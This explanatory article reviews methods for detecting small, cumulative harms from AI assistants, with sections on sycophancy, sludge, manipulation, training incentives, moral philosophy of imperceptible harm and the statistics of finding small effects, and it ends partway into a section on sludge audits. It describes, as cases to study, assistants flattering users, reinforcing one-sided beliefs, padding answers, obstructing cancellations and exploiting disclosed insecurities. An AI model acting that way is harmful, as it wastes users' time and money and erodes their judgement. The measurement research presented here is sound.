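# Detecting small, diffuse harms that AI assistants impose on users over time

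## What small, diffuse harms are and why they go unnoticed

A small, diffuse harm from an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a loss too slight to matter in any one conversation that becomes serious when it repeats for one user or spreads over many. Users may lose time, money, judgement or human contact. Much of the work on assistant safety instead concerns outputs that a reviewer can recognise as bad on sight, such as instructions for a weapon or a leaked password. Researchers use several names for small, diffuse harms, including accumulative risk and longitudinal risk, and borrow methods for finding them from statistics, consumer protection and psychology.

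*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no content rule, so a reviewer who read any one of these conversations alone would pass it. Across sessions, though, the assistant keeps confirming the same account, learns which explanations the user accepts and tailors its reassurance to them, which makes it harder for the user to consider other interpretations of the disagreement.

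The case is a scenario, and Li and colleagues do not claim that every system behaves this way. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar scenario in *Position*, in which a user wants reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated over many weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship.

### Three units and three routes

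Whether the reassurance case contains a harm depends on the unit being examined. The smallest unit is the session, which *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines as an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot. The next is the user, whose trajectory is the sequence of their sessions, including how the user and the assistant change along the way. The largest is the whole population of users.

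Mitchell and colleagues show why the unit of analysis matters with the example of a user who mentions signs of mental-health trouble ten times. Ten mentions in one session may reflect curiosity about the topic, but one mention a week for ten weeks may point to something worse, even though the amount of text is about the same.

A small loss can become serious when it is repeated. Suppose an assistant pads its answers so that each session runs two minutes longer than it should, and a user opens three sessions a day. The user probably won't complain about two minutes, but over a year the padding wastes more than 36 hours of their time.

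A small harm can also become serious by affecting many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had wasted one minute a week, the total would have been over eight million hours a week, but no single user's history would have contained a loss worth mentioning.

The last route is feedback, where each answer shapes the next request. Suppose a user loses c minutes in the first session, and the loss grows by a fraction g with each session. After n sessions the total is c × [(1 + g)ⁿ − 1] / g. If c is one minute and g is 5%, the user loses about 233 minutes over a year of weekly sessions, compared with 52 without feedback. These numbers are invented, and g could just as well be negative; at −5%, the total is about 19 minutes. Li and colleagues take the underlying idea from media research, where researchers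 hold that what people choose to watch and how it affects them influence each other. They stress that such spirals do not always escalate.

Li and colleagues suspect that assistants create a tighter feedback loop with users than social media feeds did, though this is a hypothesis about design that they have not measured. A feed ranks items that already exist, whereas an assistant can write a new justification to meet the user's latest objection. It can also infer a fear from a user's explicit remark and, where memory is on, reuse that inference in a later conversation about another subject.

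### Nudges, dark patterns, sludge, manipulation and sycophancy

A nudge is a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding anything or changing prices much. An assistant nudges its user when it lists the annual plan above the monthly one. Suggesting a backup before deleting files is also a nudge, and one that most users would welcome.

A dark pattern steers users against their own interests through deception, pressure or obstruction. A companion app might answer "goodbye" with a plea to stay, or a shopping assistant might falsely claim that a discount ends tonight.

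Sludge is unjustified friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want. For example, a user asks an assistant to cancel a subscription, and it asks why, offers a lower price, asks again, and finally gives the address of a web form. Some of this friction may be deliberate, which would also make it a dark pattern. But a badly connected help-desk bot can waste the same quarter of an hour without anyone intending it.

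Li and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean influence that undermines autonomous choice by exploiting vulnerabilities or concealing its purpose. Persuading someone with good reasons is not manipulation. An assistant would manipulate a parent if it tried to sell her a tutoring package by bringing up her earlier worry about failing her son, without disclosing the commission.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that is not warranted. For example, a user shares a business plan that identifies no customers, and the assistant praises its vision. Anderson and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from empathic support, and the distinction applies to many ordinary replies. "That sounds painful" supports the user, while "you were right to cut him off" endorses a judgement based on only one side's account.

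The reassurance case is mostly sycophancy, but Li and colleagues describe how it could lead to worse harm. Agreeable replies keep the user coming back, the user discloses more, and a system with a concealed objective could then exploit the insecurities the user has revealed. No study has yet established the whole sequence.

### Where the pressure comes from

These harms can arise without developers intending them. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare replies and mark the one they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson and colleagues point out that raters judge a reply within a session. Raters tend to prefer agreement and face-saving language, and the data doesn't include what happens to the user a month later.

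Some developers train models on users' own approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how a team working on the Meta AI chatbot collected "Love Reactions", which users give by holding a finger on a reply. The team used a million examples to train a reward model, which scores replies during training, to predict which replies would earn a Love Reaction. Each example included at most ten turns of earlier conversation. The team balanced this signal against two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one that penalises harmful completions. That is a sensible precaution, but the replies in the reassurance case would probably pass the safety model too, since none of them is a harmful completion.

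In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and the company began withdrawing the update three days after launch. The company explained, in a statement that a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The flattery was strong enough for OpenAI to act within days, but a weaker form might have remained for a long time.

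Financial incentives push in the same direction. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction, even when the user would be better off with less. A company that sells subscription tiers gains when users upgrade, and one that takes a commission gains when a recommendation leads to a purchase. A product team that keeps whichever version holds users longest will, over enough releases, select for whatever holds them, whether it helps or harms them.

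### Why reviewers miss them

Most safety tests judge whether a single output or conversation is acceptable. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave and record each failure, works this way, and so do most benchmarks. Li and colleagues give three reasons why both this kind of testing and public debate miss harms that accumulate.

One reason these harms go unnoticed is that they are less conspicuous than a dangerous answer, which a tester can copy into a report and show to a colleague. When a user slowly loses confidence in their own judgement, there is no comparable excerpt to copy, and a supportive reply looks appropriate to an outsider who has not read the forty before it.

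These harms are also hard to attribute. If a user grows lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the loneliness, the user may have turned to the assistant because they were lonely, or both.

The last reason these harms go unnoticed is that they are hard to measure. A test of an assistant's outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score. To study people over time, researchers must choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, then separate a slight effect from ordinary variation between people. Averages can also hide harm to a subgroup.

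Li and colleagues conclude that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use when it prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They do not rank slow harms above catastrophic ones. In practice, the thesis means that finding no unacceptable replies in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. This remains true when testers use longer conversations but label only the final answer.

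People learn through repetition, and advice is meant to change what they believe or do, so neither long use of an assistant nor a change in the user is evidence of harm. Some users of companion chatbots, for example, report feeling less lonely after a conversation. Anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome and connect it to the use of the assistant.

Other professions have also overlooked harm that builds up over time. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a review of 645 British case files on child neglect and other serious harm. The reviewers warned that the damage from neglect builds up over years and that practitioners easily minimise it. In England and Wales, coercive control between partners is a crime only when the behaviour is repeated or continuous. In some domestic homicides, police had assessed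 each reported incident separately, and practitioners said afterwards that they might have judged the risk differently if someone had read the assessments together.

Peart and colleagues then tested whether assistants have this weakness. They wrote five cues of distress into a long conversation about everyday tasks, either all in one message or scattered across the turns, and compared the replies with standards set by three mental health support workers. Four of the six models met those standards in 26–59% of conversations when the cues came together and in 3–6% when they were scattered. The rate fell much less for the other two, both Claude models, from 68–97% to 59–87%. Each conversation took place in a single session, and connecting remarks made months apart is presumably harder.

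The tone of the replies also makes these harms hard to notice, because a reviewer looking for hostility may miss harm from replies that sound caring. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that harm arose mostly from caring, curious replies that mirrored the user's feelings, and seldom from hostile ones. The evidence is thin (five invented personas on one platform, with a yes-or-no label for harm), but it fits the reassurance case well.

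### A list of long-term effects

Mitchell and colleagues group the effects that researchers attribute to prolonged chatbot use into four categories and explain why a short test would miss each effect.

| Family | Effects | Why they take time to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the assistant as if to a person; emotional dependence that displaces human relationships | The bond strengthens as the assistant remembers more; social habits shift only under sustained use |
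| Cognitive | Loss of skills through handing over reasoning and memory; misplaced trust | Skills fade through lack of practice; trust drifts as use becomes habitual |
| Epistemic | Reinforcement of delusions; convergence of political or moral views; persuasion spread over sessions; drift in values and goals | Accumulated context raises the risk; tiny shifts compound; each session stays below what a single-session detector picks up |
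| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems; compulsive use | Onset and escalation show only across a trajectory |

Some entries have better evidence than others. For emotional dependence, Mitchell and colleagues cite trials with chatbot users, but for the loss of skills they rely partly on a 2008 study of people using satellite navigation. The list also covers only changes in the person, so it omits the plainest small harms, such as padded answers, obstructed cancellations and unneeded upgrades, which waste the user's time or money.

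### Can a loss that nobody notices be a harm?

An assistant can harm users over time even if no single session makes anyone noticeably worse off. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used two stories about torture to answer a general form of the objection that there is nothing to detect in such cases.

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who, in the Bad Old Days, have one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but is in severe pain by the end of the day. If imperceptible effects on others could not make an act wrong, no turn of the switch would be wrong and the torturers would never do anything wrong, which is absurd. In Parfit's second case, each of the Harmless Torturers presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's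 pain perceptibly worse. Parfit holds that each torturer acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and he calls the belief that imperceptible effects cannot make an act wrong the Fifth Mistake in moral mathematics.

Parfit gives two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer slightly increases the pain of a thousand people, and these increases add up to the equivalent of one victim's agony. The second is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group whose members together inflict great suffering, which makes his act wrong even if he alone harms nobody. Parfit accepts that imperceptible harms exist, but he prefers to argue from the group because that is less controversial. He has in mind the case of a Single Torturer, who acts alone and imperceptibly worsens pain that has natural causes. Parfit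 is inclined to think this man acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree.

When an assistant repeatedly imposes a small harm on one user, the case has the structure of Derek Parfit's Bad Old Days, in which each torturer inflicts severe pain on one victim through a thousand imperceptible increases. When the harm is spread over many users, it resembles his Harmless Torturers, in which each torturer adds an imperceptible amount to every victim's pain. The difference is that one company sets its assistant's behaviour for everybody, so a single decision causes all the small harms, and the question of how to divide the blame largely goes away. That question returns when twenty companies each waste a little of the same person's time.

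Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects the idea of imperceptible pain, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He argues that Parfit's series of switches, in which a thousand switches together cause agony but no single one changes how the victim feels, cannot exist. At zero switches, the victim would say he is not in pain. If no switch changed how he felt, none would change his answer, and he would still say this at a thousand switches, when he is in agony. At least one switch must therefore make a felt difference. Kagan thinks many everyday cases involve triggering, where most acts change nothing but some cause a large effect. If a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the whole order. In general, when n acts bring a total loss B and a smaller total gain g, and the agent cannot know which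 act will trigger the loss, each act has an expected loss of B/n and a gain of only g/n, which is enough to condemn it.

Kagan's proof assumes that if a person cannot tell each state from the next, his reports must stay the same throughout the series. This is open to doubt, because the first and last states may not feel the same even if each neighbouring pair does. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion but finds his main arguments for it highly questionable. The dispute matters little for assistants, because a loss of two minutes or five dollars is perceptible, though people dismiss it as trivial. It is closer to the "perceptible, though quite small" harms that *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) discusses. Parfit treats ignoring such harms as a separate error, his Fourth Mistake. Kagan's doubt about unfelt pain does not apply to losses of time and money, since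 these are not feelings. Kagan and Parfit both condemn an act that adds a little to a large foreseeable loss.

Kagan also points out that a victim who compares state 66 with state 67 may notice no difference, yet find that state 67 differs from state 0 while state 66 does not. Similarly, a user who compares this week with last week could miss a change and notice it only when comparing this week with the time before they used the assistant.

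### Compared with what?

On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula. It fixes a default action, which for a drug might be a placebo or standard care, and defines harm as the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), where U is the person's welfare. Benefit is the expected value of max(0, U(actual) − U(default)), and the average effect of an action is benefit minus harm.

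Their medical example shows how an average can conceal harm. Half of all patients with some disease die untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, but the second treatment kills patients who would have lived without it (10% of everyone treated), and the first kills none. In the same way, an assistant that saves half its users ten minutes and delays the other half by ten minutes has an average effect of zero but an average harm of five minutes per user. Nobody can observe the same user at the same moment both with and without the assistant, so outcomes alone do not reveal the harm.

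An assistant's harm to a user can be measured against at least three baselines. Suppose a letter takes a user 30 minutes alone, 12 with her assistant, and 10 with a version that leaves out the padding. She gains 18 minutes compared with having no assistant, but loses 2 compared with using the version without padding. If she thinks it over and decides she likes the extra chat, she may not count those 2 minutes as a loss.

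Each baseline has a problem. Without an assistant, the user in the reassurance case might have called her sister or lain awake going over the quarrel alone, and whether the assistant harmed her depends on which she would have done. A researcher has to build a neutral assistant, and someone must decide how much warmth is neutral. For changes in belief or values, the right test seems to be what the user would endorse on reflection, but the assistant may have shaped the judgement she uses to reflect. Her approval at the time is a poor substitute because users approve of some conversations that harm them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets out a rival formal definition that compares outcomes with a default level of welfare instead of a default action, but choosing the default is the complicated part there too.

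Researchers should choose a comparison based on the claim they want to test. To show that a flattering style harms people, they need to compare assistants that differ only in style. Showing that people would be better off using assistants less requires a comparison with people who use them less, and a good result from either comparison doesn't answer the other question.

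## The statistics of finding small effects

Once researchers have chosen a comparison, they need enough data to see the difference they are looking for. A test that finds nothing may have been too small. A fault that testers rarely see can still affect almost every regular user.

### How a rare fault reaches most users

Suppose an assistant gives subtly bad advice in 0.5% of conversations, and a regular user has 900 conversations with it, or about three a day for ten months. If every conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance that none of the 900 contains bad advice is 0.995⁹⁰⁰, or 1.1%. The other 98.9% of regular users get bad advice at least once, and half of all regular users have received it by their 139th conversation. In general, the chance of getting bad advice at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the rate of bad advice per conversation and n is the number of conversations.

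Real faults are rarely so evenly spread, because many appear only with certain topics that some users never raise. Suppose instead that 5% of users get bad advice in 10% of their conversations, and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but each affected user now gets bad advice about 90 times. If the harm builds up through repetition, those users are much worse off than anyone in the first example, and the fault rate per conversation does not show this.

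### What a clean test rules out

Testers who find no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. If testers run 500 conversations and see no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Such a test would miss a fault with a rate of 0.5% 8% of the time, and the fault would then reach nearly every regular user. Testers would need 30,000 conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

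The limit holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. A limit estimated from five hundred short sessions about homework does not apply to a user who discusses her divorce with the assistant every evening for a month.

The rule of three also covers only the failures that the testers' method can recognise. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but that limit applies only to failures that trigger the check, which fired only when the assistant crashed or broke a fixed rule. A language model that graded a set of 220 conversations recorded a suspected bug 125 times, but the pass-or-fail decision did not use its notes.

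Many of the defects the check missed could be seen only by comparing one turn with another. In one scenario, a user asks what is in her cart, says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. To judge the reply, a reviewer has to compare the allergy with the contents of the cart. Zhang and colleagues wrote their test scenarios to include many cases like this, so the check would probably do better on conversations with ordinary customers.

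### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually express the difference between two groups of users as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals. It shows how large an effect is compared with the ordinary variation between people. If users' weekly time on a chore has a standard deviation of 100 minutes, an assistant that adds two minutes a week has an effect of d = 0.02.

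The number of people needed also depends on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist and want an 80% chance, called power, of detecting one that does. The number of people per group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The figures below use the invented chore.

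| Effect size d | Weekly loss | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 minutes | 392 |
| 0.05 | 5 minutes | 6,272 |
| 0.02 | 2 minutes | 39,200 |

Comparing rates of rare events requires large samples for the same reason. Testers need about 4,700 independent conversations with each of two assistants to distinguish one that gives bad advice in 0.5% of conversations from one that does so in 1%.

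A study that is too small can miss a real effect, and its significant results tend to exaggerate the effect or get its direction wrong. Suppose the true effect is 0.02 and researchers recruit 392 people per group. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so it reaches statistical significance only if it is at least 0.14 away from zero, seven times the true effect. About one in five significant results would point in the wrong direction. If the result is not significant, the confidence interval still extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so the researchers have not shown that the assistant is harmless.

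Psychologists often report a correlation, r, instead of d. With two groups of equal size, a small d is about twice r. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, estimate that distinguishing r = .05 from zero takes 1,500 people. But a study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, and 80% power would require about 3,100 people.

Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by removing some of the variation between people. If a measurement taken before the study correlates at 0.7 with the same measurement afterwards, adjusting for it roughly halves the required sample. For comparisons between two models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting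 the scores removes this shared difficulty.

But a very large sample does not remove bias. Davis-Stober (2023) cites the psychologist Jacob Cohen's point that two population averages are never exactly equal, so with enough data researchers will always find some difference. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, describe a related problem called "crud", the tendency of everything in a large psychological data set to correlate slightly with everything else. In some fields, researchers think these background correlations reach r = .10. That corresponds to d = 0.2, ten times the effect of the two-minute loss. If heavy and light users of an assistant differ by d = 0.02, the difference probably means nothing, even with millions of people in the data. Random assignment solves this problem because it leaves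 only chance differences between the groups.

### When the average hides a harmed minority

An average effect of d = 0.02 could mean that every user loses a little, or that 2% of users suffer a very large effect (d = 1) and the other 98% suffer none. A researcher who sees only the average can't tell which, and may dismiss serious harm to one user in fifty as trivial.

Funder and Ozer cite a real example of this ambiguity from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Grades rose by an average of 0.1 points on a four-point scale because of lessons that encouraged students to believe they could improve. That average could come from a full-point gain for 10% of students and no change for the rest. Primbs and colleagues use the example of bulletproof vests, which have a tiny effect on survival across the population because most people never get shot, but a large effect among people who do.

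Counting extreme cases instead of comparing averages doesn't help much here. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and researchers count the users who score more than two standard deviations worse than the normal average. The harmed 2% raise that share only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Detecting this rise takes about 50,000 people per group, more than the 39,200 needed to detect the change in the average.

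Knowing who is at risk helps much more. If the effect on vulnerable users is d = 1, a study of them alone needs only about 16 people per group. If they make up 2% of users, the researchers would have to screen around 1,600 people to find 32 of them, but that is far less work than recruiting 78,400. However, they must guess what makes these users vulnerable, and measure it, before the study begins.

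### False alarms when cases are rare

Reading conversations by hand is slow, so researchers often use a classifier, a model that labels each conversation. They measure its accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag.

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 true cases. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are true cases. Reporting the share of all conversations that were flagged, about 1.1%, as the rate of harm would overstate it about elevenfold. The classifier is still useful for finding examples, since about one in twelve flagged conversations is a true case,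 compared with one in a thousand overall.

There is a standard correction for the count, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the relation between the flagged share and the true rate:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

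In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001, the correct answer. But the correction works only if researchers know the classifier's error rates precisely. If they believed the specificity was 99.1% instead of 99.0%, they would estimate a rate of 0.21%, twice the truth. If they believed it was 98.9%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. To know the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, they would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate the human labelling that shortens the interval.

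A check with low sensitivity undercounts defects. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a check catches a fifth of defects, raises no false alarms and finds a defect rate of 10%, the true rate is about 50%. They also point out that this correction is useless when the check finds no defects, because there is nothing to scale up.

Comparing two assistants adds another risk, because the classifier may make different errors on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a classifier's quality as J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. When one model graded biology answers, its J was 0.09 for answers from one assistant and 0.38 for answers from another. Correcting both assistants' biology scores with a single set of error rates could make the more accurate assistant appear, with high confidence, to be worse. Fiedler therefore advises checking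 J separately for each assistant. Even with the high J of 0.89 in the invented example, if a new version of the assistant used a warmer style that lowered specificity from 99% to 98.8%, the flagged share would rise by 0.2 points without any change in harm.

If the error rates do stay constant, a classifier that estimates the true rate poorly can still reveal a change in it. Suppose the true rate doubles to 0.2%. In a weekly sample of 100,000 conversations, each from a different user, the flagged share rises from 1.09% to 1.18%, an increase of almost three times the share's standard error.

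### Many conversations from the same users

Taking each conversation from a different user matters because conversations from the same user resemble one another. Someone who asks for reassurance on Monday is likely to ask again on Thursday, so the second conversation gives less new information than one with a stranger would. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation that lies between users. They then calculate the design effect,

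1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per user. Suppose a data set holds 50 conversations from each of 1,000 users and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the 50,000 conversations are worth only about 8,500 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would report standard errors less than half as wide as they should be.

At ρ = 0.1, conversations from one user never provide more information than ten independent ones, however many are collected, so adding users is usually better than collecting more conversations from the same people. The rule of three needs the same adjustment. If 10 scripts are each run 50 times without a failure, the 500 trials count as only about 85 independent ones at the same ρ, and the true failure rate could be as high as 3.5% instead of 0.6%.

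Miller found sizeable design effects in ordinary tests of language models. One reading test asks many questions about each passage, and the standard error that accounted for this grouping was three times the naive one, which treats every question as independent. The ratio was 1.9 for a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, and only 1.1 for another reading test. Because the effect varies so much, analysts should measure how closely results within a group resemble each other in their own data.

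### Detecting slow drift

An assistant may also get slightly worse over many weeks, as developers release updates or users change their habits. A team could compare each week's figure with a baseline and investigate when the gap exceeds three standard errors. This catches sudden failures, but a small, lasting shift may stay below the threshold for most of a year.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the weekly evidence instead. The team first converts each week's figure into a score, z, by subtracting the baseline average and dividing by the standard error. It then updates a running total:

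S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The total, S, can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks does not offset a later run of bad ones. When S exceeds a limit h, the chart raises an alarm. A second total can detect changes in the other direction. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k at half the shift that the team wants to detect quickly.

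Suppose the weekly scores are 1.4, 0.2, 1.9, 0.8, −0.3, 2.1, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.7. With k = 0.5, the running totals are 0.9, 0.6, 2.0, 2.3, 1.5, 3.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 5.2. With the limit at 5, the alarm sounds in week nine, although no weekly score came close to 3.

To compare such charts, engineers use the average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals a problem. A good chart has a long run length when nothing has changed and a short one when something has. Figures from JMP, another statistics program, allow a comparison for k = 0.5 and h = 5, here with one sample a week:

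| Lasting shift, in standard errors | Average weeks to an alarm, single-week test | Average weeks to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

The cumulative sum detects a lasting shift of one standard error in about 10 weeks instead of 44, and it raises fewer false alarms.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the team compared each month only with the month before, a steady decline would look like a series of negligible changes, as it does to Kagan's victim, who compares state 66 only with state 67. The weakness of a fixed baseline is that users and seasons change too. An alarm shows that something has shifted, but the cause might be an influx of students in September.

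Mitchell and colleagues would also like to follow individuals, because a chart of the population average would miss a few users who were getting rapidly worse. They would turn each user's conversations into a series of measurements and look for the point at which a change speeds up. But if a company ran a separate chart for each of a million users, and each chart gave a false alarm every 465 weeks, it would get over 2,000 false alarms a week. It would need a much higher limit or a second, more careful check before acting on an alarm.

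### Do small effects accumulate?

Psychologists have long disputed whether a small effect measured once becomes a large one over time. The dispute began with *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, in which Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variation in whether a major league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill between players. If players succeed 27% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the answer is 0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73), or about 0.3%. The median guess among the psychologists and students he surveyed at Yale was 25%.

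Skill still matters because it affects every turn at bat, while luck varies from one turn to the next. Over a season of 550 turns, Abelson's figures imply that skill accounts for about 64% of the variation in players' averages. Funder and Ozer extend the argument to social life. If an agreeable student's manner improves each encounter with an effect of only r = .05, and she has 20 encounters a day, in less than a month she has as many encounters as a player has turns at bat in a season.

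Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that most psychological effects accumulate as batting skill does. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, list several ways an effect can fade. People get used to a repeated stimulus, push back against attempts to influence them, or return to their usual level of happiness after a disturbance. Primbs and colleagues complain that researchers on unconscious bias have long claimed that small effects accumulate without showing that they do. A recent reply, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, shows that the long-term effect can be smaller than the one-time effect even when people don't get used to the stimulus.

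Both sides may be right about the cases they have in mind. Abelson himself said that accumulation depends on the process, and Funder and Ozer acknowledge that responses to a repeated stimulus can level off or stop. They also give an example in which the cause goes away but its consequences remain. A worker comes home tired and irritable each evening and recovers overnight, but the quarrels with her husband may still damage the marriage.

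For assistants, it helps to separate the total loss from the effect size. Suppose an assistant wastes two minutes in every session. After 50 sessions the user has lost 100 minutes, but the effect size has not grown 50-fold, because users also differ from one another in lasting ways. Some are simply slower or chattier, and those differences add up as well. In Abelson's model, by contrast, skill is the only lasting difference between players. If the effect in one session is d and the sessions resemble one another by ρ, the effect on a user's average over n sessions is

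d × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

With d = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, the effect size is 0.058 after 50 sessions and can never exceed 0.063. This still helps researchers, who would need about 4,600 people per group instead of 39,200. But the modest effect size is no reason to be less concerned about the 100 minutes.

The argument that small harms add up is therefore strongest for time and money, because users don't get back the minutes and dollars they lose in each session. But users may adapt, for example by learning to skim padded answers. A two-minute loss that shrank by 5% each session would never total more than 40 minutes. For loneliness, beliefs and skills, the critics are right that a small effect after one session is not evidence of a large effect after a year. Researchers have to follow people for long enough to measure the long-term effect directly.

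### Testing many outcomes and subgroups

Since nobody knows in advance which harm an assistant causes or whom it affects, researchers are tempted to test many outcomes in many groups. If they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the assistant affects none of them, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. If they repeat the tests in ten subgroups, they should expect about ten false findings. A critic or a company could then publish only the findings that support its position.

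One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no effect, from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results. It finds the largest p-value that is at most 0.05 × its rank / m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

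Suppose five outcomes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.30. Two are significant under Holm's procedure and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg suits an early search for possible harms, where a follow-up study can catch mistakes. A public accusation calls for Holm's stricter procedure. Either correction has to count every test the researchers ran. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies one procedure or the other to all the comparisons between models, including those a user might prefer not to report.

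Testing several outcomes requires a stricter threshold for each one, and so a larger sample. With 20 outcomes and the simplest correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/20, the required sample almost doubles, to about 75,000 people per group for an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers can often use a smaller sample by naming one main outcome before the study starts and treating the rest as leads for a later study.

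The required sample is much smaller when the harm is concentrated. Suppose researchers test 200 combinations of outcome and subgroup, and one subgroup suffers an effect of d = 1. Even with the simplest correction for all 200 tests, they need only about 41 members of that subgroup in each arm of the study. Looking for a badly harmed minority is therefore a reasonable use of a large experiment, provided the researchers recorded the characteristics that set that minority apart.

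## Sludge audits: measuring friction step by step

Researchers who compare average times between two groups may need tens of thousands of users to detect a two-minute loss. If the loss comes from a fixed procedure, such as a cancellation form that every user must fill in, an investigator can find it with far less effort by going through the procedure and timing each step. A sludge audit builds on this idea by measuring the steps, time and drop-outs in a process and comparing them with what the process needs.

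### Where the idea came from

The economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "sludge" in 2018. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) then called on governments and companies to look for it regularly. One of its examples is a television service that customers can join with about one click, but must wait on the phone and answer a series of questions to cancel.

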